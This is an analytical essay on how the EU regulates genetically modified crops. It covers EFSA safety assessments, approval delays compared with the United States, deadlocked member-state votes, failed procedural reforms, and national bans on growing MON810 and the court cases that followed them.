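Austria and Germany, which both had bans on GM cultivation, sent two-thirds of the comments on GA21 and made 36 of the 43 challenges to rigour. Mastroeni and colleagues see this pattern as delaying tactics and blame the lack of clear criteria for sufficient evidence, which means an authority can always ask for one more study. That seems plausible for Austria and Germany, but the Bt11 comments fit the theory less well. Belgium raised nine of the 17 challenges on Bt11 and Austria only one, and the British authorities, whose country generally favoured GM crops, asked for more data on both crops. The researchers also classified the comments themselves and drew on the applicant's files, so their inference about motives deserves some caution.

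EFSA resisted many of the challenges. Sometimes it asked Syngenta for all the data from a study the company had already done, and sometimes it ruled that an earlier approval or published study was enough. It generally accepted Syngenta's hypotheses but set out the governments' strongest concerns in its final reports. It found GA21 as safe as its counterpart, but advised monitoring the use of the herbicide.

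A favourable opinion from EFSA could still leave an application undecided for years, as happened with Bt11. Syngenta applied to grow the crop in 1996 and had to resubmit the dossier several times as the EU changed its institutions and laws. EFSA supported the crop in 2005 and twice answered further objections. In 2007 the Commission decided to refuse it as a precaution because scientific uncertainty remained. EFSA reviewed the studies behind that decision and repeated its earlier conclusion in 2008. The Commission then reversed itself and proposed approval. EU governments voted on the proposal in February 2009, 13 years after the application, and reached no majority.

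### Approval times and what they measure

*Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2017) provides the most widely used figures on delay. It reports that the EU took an average of 1,763 days to approve a GM crop between 1996 and 2015. The United States took an average of 1,321 days for crops that entered its system up to 1997, and 2,467 days for those that entered from 1998 to 2015. Taken at face value, the later US figure means that American approval was much slower than European approval.

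The American and European approval times cover different periods. The American count starts when a developer first asks for permission to run a field trial and ends when the Department of Agriculture releases the crop from regulation, so it includes years in which the company is still testing its product. The European count starts when the company files its application, usually after the field trials are over. *Analyzing Regulatory-induced Economic Challenges on the Adoption of Transgenic Crops* (Smart, 2022), a thesis that includes the study, breaks the averages down by stage.

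| Average days | EU, 1996–2015 | United States, 1998–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Field trials | not counted | 1,614 |
| Application through a member state | 263 | no such stage |
| Safety assessment (US: review of the petition) | 929 | 889 |
| Political decision | 594 | no such stage |
| Whole process | 1,763 | 2,467 |

The stages do not add up exactly, because the number of crops with known dates varies by stage. Smart and colleagues declined to compare the totals and instead looked at 26 events that had passed through both systems. American officials took 686 days on average to review them, and EU assessors took 995. The EU was slower even though it was considering only imports and the United States had approved all the crops first. Timing may explain part of the gap, since American reviews averaged only 210 days before 1998 and some of the 26 events probably date from then.

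Political deadlock explains only part of the delay in European approvals. More than half of the average wait fell in the scientific stage, which tended to lengthen over the years while the political stage shortened by 7–8% a year. Removing the votes altogether would have saved less than two years out of nearly five.

But the split does not rule out politicians as a cause of the delay, because the 929 days combine EFSA's working time, the time applicants took to produce data, and time spent on questions from governments that were never going to support the crop. Smart and colleagues included the clock-stops because a delay costs a company money whoever causes it. The averages cover only crops that completed the process, so an application such as Bt11's, still without a decision after 13 years, does not lengthen them. Only two of the EU applications in the sample were for cultivation, so the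 figures describe the import system and are almost no guide to the system for planting, where the deadlock is worst.

More recent evidence suggests that imports can now move faster. Bayer's soybean MON 94637 took 860 days from application to authorisation, less than half the earlier average, though it is a single product. The committee stage can be short too. The European Commission (2026) told the Parliament that it had authorised one product in February 2026, 136 days after the first vote. In another reply, the European Commission (2026) gave dates for a second product that amount to 88 days. Full reviews in the United States have not become much faster. The Breakthrough Institute's *Some Biotechnology Product Reviews Have Gotten Faster, Despite Changing Regulations* counted 30 petitions that the Department of Agriculture decided between 2015 and 2025. The department missed its 180-day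 deadline on all 30 and took more than 360 days on 22.

### What compliance costs

Smart cites an industry survey that put the average cost of bringing a new GM crop to market at $136 million between 2008 and 2012. Regulation accounted for $35 million of this, about half for safety studies and half for registration and regulatory staff. An earlier estimate put the cost of compliance at $7.1–15.4 million for an insect-resistant maize and $6.2–14.5 million for a herbicide-tolerant one. Neither estimate separates the cost of meeting EU requirements from the cost of meeting other countries' requirements.

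A fixed cost of this size matters most to small developers. Bayer can spread it over millions of hectares of soya, but a university with a disease-resistant vegetable cannot. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues argue that the EU's rules have concentrated the market as a result, and the Breakthrough Institute makes the same complaint about American petitions, most of which come from large companies. High costs can therefore narrow the range of crops even without political interference.

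### Whether the demands are excessive

The industry's case is strongest on stacks. American, Canadian and Australian regulators generally require no new safety assessment of a stack if they have already approved the parent events. EFSA assesses each parent before it begins on the stack, which takes about as long again. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues say nobody has yet identified a harmful interaction between events in a stack. They propose that applicants first submit data on stability, protein levels and possible interactions, and run further studies only if those data give reason to. This seems a sensible compromise, because it would still check for the one risk specific to stacks.

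Their claims about speed are weaker. They contrast an average of four years for an EU import permit with one or two years for permission to grow a single event in most other countries. The United States does not fit that range, since the review of the petition alone averaged 889 days, or about 2.4 years, from 1998 to 2015.

Critics who find the rules too weak share the European Parliament's concerns about long-term effects and herbicide residues, and some also distrust companies' safety studies of their own products. G-TwYST fed rats Roundup-treated NK603 for two years and found no harm, which weakens the case for requiring such long trials for every crop. Distrust of company studies is harder to answer, because publicly funded trials like this one are expensive and most crops will never have one.

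The EU is unlikely to change these rules soon. According to Global Affairs Canada's *The Seventeenth Canada-EU Dialogue on Biotech Market Access Issues* (2026), Canadian officials complained about slow assessments at a meeting in December 2025 and asked about simpler rules for stacks and renewals. Canada's own permits do not expire, although the government can withdraw one if new evidence emerges. The Commission replied that it planned no change to either set of rules. EFSA said it was reviewing its 20 years of experience with stacks, and the Commission's proposed Biotech Act would let EFSA give companies more advice before they apply.

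## How member states vote and why the result is "no opinion"

Since the 2003 food and feed regulation took effect, the member states have never reached a qualified majority to authorise or refuse a GM crop. This is partly because governments disagree, but also because the voting rules make it as hard to reject a draft as to approve it, and each abstention makes both harder.

### Two votes, then the Commission

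On 29 June 2026, the Commission renewed the permits for the maize NK603 × T25 and Bayer's soybean MON 87705. EFSA had found no new hazards in the soybean, but neither committee had reached an opinion on it, according to *Genetically modified soybean MON 87705* (2026), a resolution objecting to the renewal that the European Parliament passed nine days later.

The Commission must adopt a draft if a qualified majority votes for it, and may not adopt it if a qualified majority votes against it. If the Standing Committee delivers "no opinion", the Commission may adopt the draft at once in many policy areas, but not when the draft concerns the health or safety of people, animals or plants. Drafts on GM crops therefore go to the Appeal Committee.

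The EU created the Appeal Committee in 2011 to have disputed drafts considered at a more political level, but most governments send staff from their permanent missions in Brussels rather than ministers. In its first five years, the committee handled 40 drafts from all policy areas and returned "no opinion" on 36 of them, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017).

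Under the earlier rules, the Commission had to adopt its own draft if governments failed to agree at the second vote. Since 2011 it "may" adopt the draft, because lawmakers wanted it to be able to reconsider. They also asked it to avoid, as far as possible, going against any "predominant position" among governments on sensitive matters such as food safety.

The Commission has little of this freedom for GM crops, because it must decide on every valid application. In 2013 the EU's General Court ruled, in a case brought by the seed company Pioneer, that the Commission had failed to act when it stopped pursuing an application after an inconclusive vote. The Commission could refuse an application, but it thinks a court would uphold the refusal only if it rested on an overriding public interest, and it has found none. It is therefore nearly obliged to authorise an import that has a favourable EFSA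 opinion.

### How nineteen governments failed to reject a maize

In February 2014, EU ministers considered whether to let farmers grow maize 1507, an insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant crop for which Pioneer had first sought approval in 2001. In an informal Council vote, where ministers declared how they intended to vote, five governments supported approval, nineteen opposed it and four abstained.

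Each country then had a fixed number of votes, which rose with population but favoured small states. *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) lists the weights. The 28 states held 352 votes, and a qualified majority required 260.

| Position | Member states | Votes | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | United Kingdom (29), Spain (27), Sweden (10), Finland (7), Estonia (4) | 77 | 25% |
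| Against | The other nineteen | 210 | 53% |
| Abstaining | Germany (29), Belgium (12), Czech Republic (12), Portugal (12) | 65 | 22% |

The opponents had just under 60% of the votes, 50 short of the number needed to reject the draft. Germany and any two of the other abstaining countries could have made up the difference by voting against it. The five supporters could not have blocked rejection on their own, because that took 93 votes and they had 77. The four abstaining governments therefore prevented the draft's rejection without having to defend the crop at home.

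In November 2014 the EU replaced these weights with the current rule, which requires 55% of the states representing 65% of the population. The nineteen opponents would have failed under that rule too, with about 53% of the population, but Germany's vote would have taken them past the threshold. Britain had consistently voted for crops that EFSA supported, so the agricultural economist Alan Matthews asked in *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (CAP Reform, 2017) whether its departure would break the deadlock. He found that the opponents would still fall short if every other country repeated its 2014 vote.

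Votes on imports usually divide differently. When ministers voted on renewing the permit for the herbicide-tolerant soybean 40-3-2, the governments in favour held 181 votes and those against held 80, but approval required 255 of the 345 votes at the time. Countries holding the remaining 84 votes abstained or took no position. If they had all voted yes, the renewal would have passed with 265 votes.

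### What decides a country's vote

The committees do not publish how each country voted, so Smart, Blum and Wesseler collected results from two trade newsletters, AgraFacts and AgraFocus. The results cover 50 events between late 2003 and early 2015, with 61 ballots in the Standing Committee and 57 in the Council or the Appeal Committee. They asked whether votes depended on the crop or the country, and they counted abstentions and absences as opposition because these also prevent a majority for approval.

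Their statistical model of the second-stage votes reached a pseudo-R² of 0.44 using only the identity of the voting country. Pseudo-R² measures how much a model improves on one that uses no information about the individual votes. Adding the plant species, the trait, the intended use, the applicant's home region and the year raised the figure only to 0.47. The corresponding figures for the Standing Committee were 0.45 and 0.49.

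Some countries almost always voted the same way. In the second-stage ballots, the Netherlands supported every crop and Austria supported none. The largest countries mattered most, because a majority was very hard to reach without them. In 36 Standing Committee ballots between 2007 and mid-2013, France and Poland each withheld a vote needed for approval on 35 occasions, Italy on 32 and Germany on 17.

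So governments seem to vote on GM crops as a category and pay little attention to the particular soybean or maize. But Smart and colleagues go too far in concluding that a crop's intended use plays no apparent role. Only about 2% of their second-stage data concerned cultivation. In the Standing Committee, where they had more such cases, crops intended for planting received significantly fewer yes votes. Their data also omit the informal vote on maize 1507, in which the Netherlands voted no despite its record of supporting every crop at that stage.

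A government can vote the same way every time without ignoring the science. Every crop in the sample had a favourable opinion from EFSA, so a government that always follows EFSA would always vote yes. Consistent no votes are harder to reconcile with case-by-case assessment, but a government could still vote that way on principle. For example, a government that thinks every crop needs longer testing than EFSA requires would have the same objection each time.

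Mühlböck and Tosun (2018), in *Responsiveness to Different National Interests*, examined every authorisation request the Council voted on from 2004 to 2014 to explain why countries vote differently. They found that public opinion, party politics and the structure of the national economy all influenced ministers' votes. In an earlier version, summarised by Smart and colleagues, their measures included public fear of GMOs, farming's share of employment, the amount of organic farming and the political family of the minister's party. The findings fit the Commission's view that most objections are not scientific, but they do not show whether ministers who vote no are giving in to voters or agree with them.

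Smart and colleagues also found that governments had become slightly more willing to vote yes over the years, but doubted that the trend would last long enough to produce a majority. The inconclusive votes of 2026 suggest they were right.

### The one majority on record

The European Commission wrote in 2015 that governments had never reached a qualified majority on a GM authorisation under the 2003 regulation. Smart and colleagues list one exception in a paper published that same year. In the Standing Committee, a rice called LLRICE601 received 256 votes, with 255 needed, and no country voted against it.

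The most likely explanation is that this vote was not about an authorisation. The EU has never approved LLRICE601. In 2006, after traces of it turned up in American rice, the Commission ordered emergency testing of imports, and in 2010 it relaxed those controls. Relaxing them would have needed a committee vote, which could easily have passed without opposition. If that was the vote the newsletters reported, governments did once reach a majority on a GM event, as the study says, but never on an authorisation, as the Commission says.

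Member states had approved a genetically modified crop by vote before the 2003 regulation. In 1998, ten of the fifteen voted in favour of allowing MON810 to be cultivated, one voted against and four abstained, which was enough for approval.

### How rare "no opinion" is elsewhere

Committees of member-state representatives vote on well over a thousand Commission drafts a year, on subjects from customs to fisheries, and nearly always reach an opinion. The Commission's figures for all policy areas follow.

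| Year | Votes | "No opinion" | Share | Sent to the Appeal Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,946 | 82 | 4.2% | 9 |
| 2013 | 1,959 | 53 | 2.7% | 28 |
| 2014 | 1,908 | 46 | 2.4% | 21 |
| 2015 | 1,726 | 36 | 2.1% | 10 |

Votes on GM authorisations end in "no opinion" every time, and votes on pesticides sometimes do too. Most of the drafts that reached the Appeal Committee concerned either GMOs or pesticides, and in 2016 governments failed to agree on whether to extend the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate. The voting rules alone cannot explain the deadlock, since governments use the same rules to agree on almost everything else. Deadlock seems to occur when the EU's scientists have cleared a product that many voters distrust.

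### Attempts to change the procedure

Jean-Claude Juncker promised to review the system when he became Commission president in 2014. In April 2015 his Commission proposed that the opt-out governments had just gained for cultivation should also cover food and feed. Under the proposal, a country could have restricted or banned the use of an approved GM food or feed on its territory for compelling reasons other than health or the environment, as long as it respected the single market and WTO rules.

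The Commission also considered letting each country issue its own permits and creating a special majority rule for GMOs alone, but rejected both. It thought a single system protected people and the internal market better than national permits would.

The proposal was weak because a ban on imported feed is also a barrier to trade between member states, so a government would have had to defend each ban under the treaty rules on free movement of goods. Parliament's environment committee also complained that the Commission had not assessed the effects or the alternatives, and recommended rejection. The full Parliament rejected the proposal in October 2015, but the Commission did not withdraw it. In December 2024 the proposal had still not had its first reading in the Council, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation.

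The cultivation opt-out probably softened votes a little. By January 2017, nineteen countries had used it to exclude maize 1507 from all or part of their territory. When the Standing Committee voted on the maize again that month, eight countries voted for, thirteen voted against and seven abstained. Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania had moved from no to yes since 2014, and three other opponents now abstained, while Sweden had moved from yes to no. But some governments still voted to stop other countries from growing a crop they had already kept off their own land.

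In February 2017 the Commission turned to the voting procedure itself and proposed four changes to the Appeal Committee:

- It would count only countries that voted for or against, provided that more than half of the member states did so.
- It could meet again, with ministers present, if the first meeting reached no opinion.
- It would publish each country's vote.
- The Commission could ask the Council for a non-binding opinion if the deadlock continued.

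The first change could have decided the 2014 vote on maize 1507. Without the four abstaining countries, the nineteen opponents made up 79% of the states voting and about 68% of their population, enough to reject the crop. The January 2017 vote would still have been inconclusive, because the thirteen opponents represented only about 43% of the population of the states voting. The change would have produced more decisions, including some refusals, without ending the deadlock.

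The European Parliament wanted to go much further. Its *Mechanisms for control by Member States of the Commission’s exercise* (2020) records that MEPs voted, by 429 to 85 with 182 abstentions, to allow authorisations in health-related areas only if the committee gave a positive opinion. They also wanted governments to explain their votes and abstentions. Given the voting record since 2003, requiring a positive opinion would have stopped every GM import permit and renewal, including those for the soya that European farmers feed to their livestock.

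The governments never took the reform forward. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as the European Law Blog's *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (2025) reports. The governments had little reason to want the change, because under the existing rules a minister can abstain or vote no, and the feed is still imported while the Commission takes the blame.

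Plant scientists have proposed a different solution for cultivation. Dennis Eriksson of the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences and twelve co-authors suggested letting any country authorise a crop for its own farmers once it had passed EFSA's assessment, according to Lund University, where one of them works. The Commission would then not have to make a decision that many governments oppose. The proposal would not solve the problem for imports, which can cross borders once they are inside the single market.

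### Parliament's objections

Parliament can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers, but its objections do not bind the Commission. Members passed 36 objections to GMO authorisations in the term that ended in 2019 and 38 in the next. By 21 October 2026 they had passed another 31 in the current term, according to Votemap's *Objection to the renewal of the authorisation for GM soya MON 87769*, which records how members vote.

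The latest objection, to renewing the approval of a soybean with an altered oil, passed by 442 votes to 196, with 9 abstentions. EFSA had supported the renewal in January, but the Standing Committee and then the Appeal Committee had returned "no opinion", the Appeal Committee only the day before the vote. Most of the centre-right European People's Party voted against the objection, the liberals split almost evenly, and the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left supported it. Most members of the three groups to the right of the European People's Party also supported it, but it would have passed by 293 to 170 without those three groups' votes. Votemap found a similar pattern in all 31 votes.

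The resolution also shows that a renewal can have little practical effect. The permit holder had said that nobody imported the soybean or its edible oil into the EU during the first authorisation. Members argued that EFSA therefore could not check its assumptions about how much of it people would eat. That is a fair point, but the lack of imports also means that the crop had not exposed anyone in the EU to any risk.

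Parliament sometimes objects too late to influence the decision. It voted against the renewal of the soybean MON 87705 by 466 to 175, with 16 abstentions, after the Commission had already renewed it (European Parliament, 2026). HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)* (2026) records another objection, passed by 417 votes to 167, to a maize stack that the Commission had authorised on the same day it renewed the soybean.

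### Does politics override science?

Eriksson says that several countries regularly vote in a way that seems "politically rather than scientifically motivated", and the two voting studies support that description. But votes on imports rarely override the scientific advice, because they rarely change the outcome. *Thirty six objections and counting* (2019), an article by the Greens/EFA group in the Parliament, lists what became of the 36 crops to which members had objected by May 2019. The Commission had already authorised 24 of them, and the Greens expected it to authorise nine more within weeks. That left three crops, and three of the objections concerned growing a crop in Europe.

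The votes on imports mainly cause delay. The claim that politics overrides science is much stronger for cultivation, where the Commission has the same legal duty to decide but has left maize 1507 without a permit despite repeated favourable opinions from EFSA.

Votes against imports may also exaggerate how strongly governments oppose them. In 2015 nine countries had invoked safeguard clauses against growing MON810, but only one had restricted GM food or feed, and only for three products. The law does not fully explain this difference, because both kinds of restriction needed a safety argument. Banning GM feed would have raised costs for livestock farmers, whereas a no vote in committee has almost no consequences for a government that expects the Commission to approve the import anyway.

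### The democratic objection

Critics say it is undemocratic to let scientific advice prevail on imports. The Commission's members are not directly elected, yet they authorise products that the elected Parliament opposes and that national governments have not endorsed. Juncker complained in 2014 that the law forced the Commission to authorise imports "even though a clear majority of Member States is against". In 2016, speaking about glyphosate, he said the rules must change "because that is not democracy".

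Juncker's statement about imports does not match his own Commission's 2015 review, which found that more countries typically voted for a GM food or feed than against it. A clear majority did oppose growing maize 1507, but his statement was about imports. Governments also keep the power to reject any draft, and elected ministers and members of the European Parliament wrote the rule that lets the Commission decide when governments fail to agree. The Commission defends the rule as necessary because a minority of countries could otherwise stop the EU from carrying out legislation it has already passed.

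That answers the charge that the Commission is defying the governments, but not the complaint that voters cannot tell whom to hold responsible. A citizen who dislikes an authorisation cannot look up how their own government voted, and the government can blame Brussels. The Greens/EFA article asked whether governments were "happy to continue hiding behind the big bad Commission". Publishing the votes would have resolved much of this complaint without changing who decides, and there seems to be no good reason to keep them confidential. The proposal to publish them ended when the Commission withdrew the 2017 package, which also contained more contentious proposals.

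## Cultivation permits and national bans on growing approved crops

When governments reach no majority, the Commission usually grants import permits within a few months but has mostly left applications to plant GM crops undecided, although it has the same legal duty to answer them. This is probably because few people press it to act on planting. Livestock farmers all over the EU would suffer if permits for soya stopped, but few people apart from the company that made it will defend a seed that no European farmer has grown. Since approvals resumed in 2004, the Commission has granted only one new permit to plant a GM crop, and farmers stopped growing that crop within two years.

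### The Amflora potato and BASF's departure

The crop was Amflora, a potato that the German chemical company BASF had modified to contain more amylopectin, a component of starch, for industrial customers. BASF applied to the Swedish authorities for permission to plant it and use it in industry, and separately to the EU for permission to turn it into animal feed. EFSA supported Amflora in 2005, according to the General Court of the European Union's press release *The General Court has annulled the Commission’s decisions concerning authorisation to place* (2013). Governments then failed to reach a majority in committee or in the Council.

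The Commission could have approved the potato at that point, but it had heard of inconsistencies between EFSA's opinions and asked EFSA to explain them. In June 2009 EFSA confirmed that Amflora posed no risk to health or the environment, though some of its experts dissented. The Commission granted both permits on 2 March 2010 without returning to the committees.

Hungary sued, with support from France, Luxembourg, Austria and Poland, and the General Court annulled the permits on 13 December 2013. It held that EFSA's new opinion had changed the scientific basis of the decision, so the Commission should have let governments vote again, since they might have voted differently. Their record made that unlikely. The court did not rule on whether the potato was safe. Hungary had attacked EFSA's science, but the judges found the procedural fault themselves, as *From Procrastination to Procedural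 Perfectionism* (2017) points out.

By then the permits were of no use, because BASF had announced in January 2012 that it would stop developing crops meant only for European farmers. It moved the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina, and planned to close sites at Gatersleben in Germany and Svalöv in Sweden, while research continued in Ghent and Berlin. DW's *Giving in?* (2012) reported that the decision eliminated about 140 jobs and that BASF had fought for 13 years to get Amflora approved. BASF promised to continue the approval procedures it had already started, according to PotatoPro's *BASF stops development of GM Potatoes* (2012), but a year later it dropped those for its potatoes (BASF, 2013).

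BASF's move to the United States is only partial evidence that the regime drives research away. In ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012), Peter Eckes, the head of BASF Plant Science, blamed "the regulatory conditions" along with the social and political climate. A BASF board member said that most consumers, farmers and politicians in many parts of Europe did not accept the technology, and the German test sites had needed constant guards. A faster permit would not have solved those problems. BASF's plant research later shrank in America too. BASF (2016) planned to cut about 350 of its roughly 700 plant biotechnology research jobs, 140 of them in North America.

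### Twenty-five years of maize 1507

The American seed company Pioneer applied in Spain on 6 July 2001 for permission to sell maize 1507 for planting. The Spanish authority found no evidence of risk in 2003, and EFSA agreed in 2005, 2006 and 2008. In May 2007 Pioneer sued the Commission for not putting a draft to a vote. The Commission called a vote while the case was pending, so the court closed the case without a ruling. The committee reached no majority in February 2009. The Commission then had to send its draft to the Council "without delay", but it had not done so a year later, and Pioneer sued again.

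In *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2013), the General Court of the European Union rejected the Commission's reasons for not putting a draft decision on a GM crop to a Council vote. The Commission argued that nobody could sue over a mere proposal. The court replied that, if so, the Commission could block a decision indefinitely and leave the applicant with no remedy. The Commission also said that it needed time to keep the Council from rejecting the draft, and that a decision on one crop might prejudge the wider debate about GM cultivation. The court answered that the risk of losing a vote did not excuse the failure to hold it, and noted that the Commission had approved Amflora during the same debate.

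From 2010 onwards, the Commission asked EFSA for several more opinions on the maize. The court ruled that the Commission could not "in a dilatory manner, repeatedly request opinions from EFSA" while it waited for new data. On 26 September 2013, the court declared that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act.

EFSA's later work was still useful, because it recommended measures to protect butterflies and moths that are not pests. A written question in the European Parliament (2013) criticised EFSA for not considering the risks linked to the maize's herbicide tolerance, and Pioneer for refusing to revise its application. Pioneer thought its monitoring plan was adequate. According to EUbusiness' *EU GM policies*, the Commission dealt with the disagreement by writing EFSA's recommendations into its draft. That was sensible and did not require years of delay.

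The judgment required the Commission to send the draft to the Council but did not require it to approve the maize. In February 2014 nineteen governments opposed the draft but fell short of the majority they needed to reject it. Under the voting rules from before 2011, which the court had held still applied to this application, the Commission had to adopt its own draft if the Council failed to decide, but it did not. It put the maize to the Standing Committee again in January 2017, and governments again reached no majority. The Amflora ruling gave the Commission some reason to hold another vote, because the scientific basis for maize 1507 had also changed since 2009, but that cannot explain the delay since then. In May 2026 MON810 was still the only GM crop with a cultivation permit, according to *Relatório de acompanhamento de 2025* (2026), a report by DGAV, the Portuguese food and veterinary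 authority.

It is not clear how much European farmers lost. In 2013 Pioneer had not decided whether to sell the maize in Europe even with a permit, according to Scientific American's *EU Prepares New Draft GMO Maize Cultivation Approval*.

### The bans on MON810

MON810 had been permitted since 1998, so a government that did not want it grown had to justify a ban. The EU's scientists had already rejected the evidence behind the bans that the WTO panel examined, but governments kept adopting new bans. Under the 2003 food and feed regulation, a government that suspects a serious risk from an approved crop must ask the Commission for emergency measures, and may act alone only if the Commission does not act.

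Italy tried this in 2013, citing new studies by two Italian research institutes. AgNavigator's *GM case* (2017) reports that the Commission consulted EFSA and found no new scientific evidence to support a ban. Italy banned the maize anyway. Giorgio Fidenato, a farmer in north-east Italy, planted it, and prosecutors charged him and two others. The Italian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Italy could rely on the precautionary principle.

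The Court answered in September 2017 that it could not, because an emergency ban requires an evident, serious risk to health or the environment. The precautionary principle "presupposes scientific uncertainty", according to the judgment as quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), and uncertainty alone does not justify such a ban. *Emergency Measures Against GMOs Between Harmonizing and De-harmonizing Trends* (Corcione, 2018) notes that the ruling confirmed an existing strict reading of these conditions. In November 2017 the Court decided another Italian case about the same ban with a short order.

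GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017), a lawyer's blog post on the judgment, explains that the EU may apply the precautionary principle in full when it decides whether to authorise a crop, but that a single country has less leeway once the crop is authorised. This makes sense because if uncertainty alone justified a national ban, any government that disliked an approval could immediately undo it at home.

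The ruling did not bring MON810 back to Italian fields, because by September 2017 Italy had a new ban that did not require scientific evidence.

### Two ways to opt out

In July 2010 the Commission first proposed rules to let governments decide on cultivation. It revived the idea in November 2013, just after the General Court had forced it to act on maize 1507, as FoodNavigator's *European Union moves toward GM corn approval* (2013) reports. The result was Directive 2015/412, which came into force in April 2015. Mary Dobbs (2015), a law lecturer, described it as a compromise that gave governments more flexibility, which the EU hoped would lead them to lift their safeguard bans and let more authorisations through.

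A government can opt out while the EU is considering an application or a renewal by asking the company, without giving a reason, to leave the country's territory out of the permit. The Commission passes the request on, and if the company does not object within 30 days, the permit excludes that territory. From 2 April to 3 October 2015, governments could also make this request for MON810, which already had its permit.

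If the company objects, or if the crop already has its permit, a government can pass its own ban, but it must then justify it. The ban must comply with EU law, treat everyone equally and go no further than its purpose requires. It must also rest on a compelling ground, such as one of these from the directive's list:

- environmental policy
- town and country planning
- land use
- social and economic effects
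- keeping GMOs out of other products
- agricultural policy
- public policy

According to EU Monitor, a site on EU legislation, a government cannot normally justify a ban on growing an approved crop by public policy alone. Its grounds also must not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment, so it cannot simply repeat a safety argument that EFSA has rejected and present it as environmental policy. Countries that grow GM crops must prevent cross-border contamination of neighbours that ban them.

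### Who opted out, and why approvals did not follow

Nineteen of the 28 member states made requests by the deadline. Belgium's request covered only Wallonia, and the United Kingdom's covered only Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The other seventeen were Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland and Slovenia. Germany kept an exception for research.

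No company appeared to have objected by late October 2015, according to *GMO cultivation patchwork Europe* (2015) on the law firm blog CMS Law-Now. The firm's lawyers expected companies to resist in later cases and force governments to give their reasons. The companies had little to gain from objecting. Monsanto, which owned MON810, had already said that it would seek no more approvals for planting in the EU, calling it "effectively a conventional seed market", according to ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013).

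Supporters had hoped that sceptical countries would stop blocking a crop for others once they could ban it at home. Truthout's *GM crops* named Spain and England as places that might then be able to grow new varieties. But the directive did not require a country that opted out to vote yes or even abstain. Some governments changed their votes on maize 1507 in January 2017, but too few to produce a majority, and the Commission remained unwilling to act without one.

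The opt-outs also made an approval worth less to companies. A company could sell a new GM maize to farmers only in nine countries, Flanders and, until Brexit, England, but would still have to pay for the full European assessment and wait years for a decision. BASF and Monsanto had lost interest before 2015, so the directive probably came too late to attract new applications even if governments had voted differently.

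### Where farmers still grow MON810

Farmers in the EU planted 148,660 hectares of MON810 in 2013, of which 136,962 were in Spain. In 2016 four countries still grew a total of 136,338 hectares, according to *Europe*, an article by Noisette (2022) for the French GMO news service Inf'OGM. Czech and Slovak farmers sowed none from 2017, although neither country had opted out. Spain had 69,149 hectares in 2024, according to Inf'OGM (2024), and Portugal had 906. For 2025, *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report by Guerrero (2025) for the US Department of Agriculture, forecast almost 70,000 hectares in Spain, and DGAV counted 575 in Portugal. These figures would put the 2025 EU total at less than half that of 2013.

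None of the countries that grew MON810 in 2015 had opted out, so national bans did not cause this fall. Guerrero attributes the limited area to the cost of irrigation and other inputs, and to the maize itself, which is worth buying only where the corn borer is a serious pest. About three-quarters of Spain's GM maize grows in the Ebro valley, where the insect is endemic. Guerrero also calls MON810 "an obsolete corn event". Farmers elsewhere might be interested in newer traits, but those traits would need approvals that the EU does not grant.

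Portugal's decline is steeper. Since 2005, 1,970 Portuguese farmers have taken the course legally required to plant GM maize, yet the authority received only 28 planting notifications in 2025. All eight growers whom inspectors questioned reported an economic gain, and seven wanted to plant the maize again. They had all grown it before, so their answers cannot explain why so many others gave it up.

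### National choice, the single market and willing farmers

Fidenato planted MON810 again in 2021. The Italian authorities ordered him to destroy the crop, then destroyed it themselves, and in 2023 they fined him €50,000 for planting in two provinces. He challenged the opt-out that Italy's ban now relied on, and two Italian courts asked the Court of Justice whether the opt-out was valid.

The Court upheld it on 5 February 2026. Its reasoning, as summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026), relies heavily on Monsanto's silence. Because Monsanto had tacitly agreed to the limit, Italy did not have to justify it and had not infringed the company's rights. Farmers could not use the free movement of goods to get around a limit that Monsanto had accepted, and their freedom to conduct a business did not entitle them to use a product that the law prohibited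 in their country. The Court also held that rules may differ between countries without being discriminatory, and that growing a crop is tied to a particular place.

The Court examined only the procedure that countries used in 2015, which did not require them to give reasons. It expressly left aside the route for governments that must justify a ban. It also asked only whether the law was "manifestly inappropriate", which is an easy test for a legislator to pass. Geraci, in *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market*, reads the judgment as recognising a right to ban GM crops for compelling political, social or economic reasons, but this goes further than the Court did.

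There is still a good case for national choice. Cultivation affects land use, landscapes and neighbouring farms, which national governments normally regulate. Winter (2016), in *Cultivation Restrictions for Genetically Modified Plants*, presents the opt-out as a way to resolve the conflict by allowing countries to differ, and suggests that it could become a model for international trade law. Before 2015, a government whose voters disliked GM crops had to claim that it had found a new danger, and EFSA then had to examine the claim. The opt-out made the debate more honest, because such a government can now refuse cultivation without claiming a danger.

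The directive does limited damage to the single market. Dobbs called it a striking example of de-harmonisation, and a company can no longer sell its seed across the EU on one permit. Italy may ban the cultivation of MON810 but may not stop anyone from importing or selling products made from it, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU court legitimises Italia ban on cultivation of GM maize* makes the same distinction. Opponents therefore have a stronger argument about farmers than about trade.

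An Italian farmer whose maize has corn borers loses an approved product, with no say in the matter, because the government asked for Italy to be excluded and a foreign company did not reply. The Court justified treating Italian and Spanish farmers differently on the ground that cultivation is local, but Italy did not have to show that anything about its land or farms made MON810 unsuitable. Italy could still have had good reasons, such as protecting neighbours who sell their maize as GM-free, a concern that is easier to test than most. In 2025 the Portuguese authority sampled five conventional maize fields to check its separation rules and found no measurable MON810 in any of them. Five fields are very few, but the result suggests that rules on buffer rows and distances can provide some of the protection a ban would.

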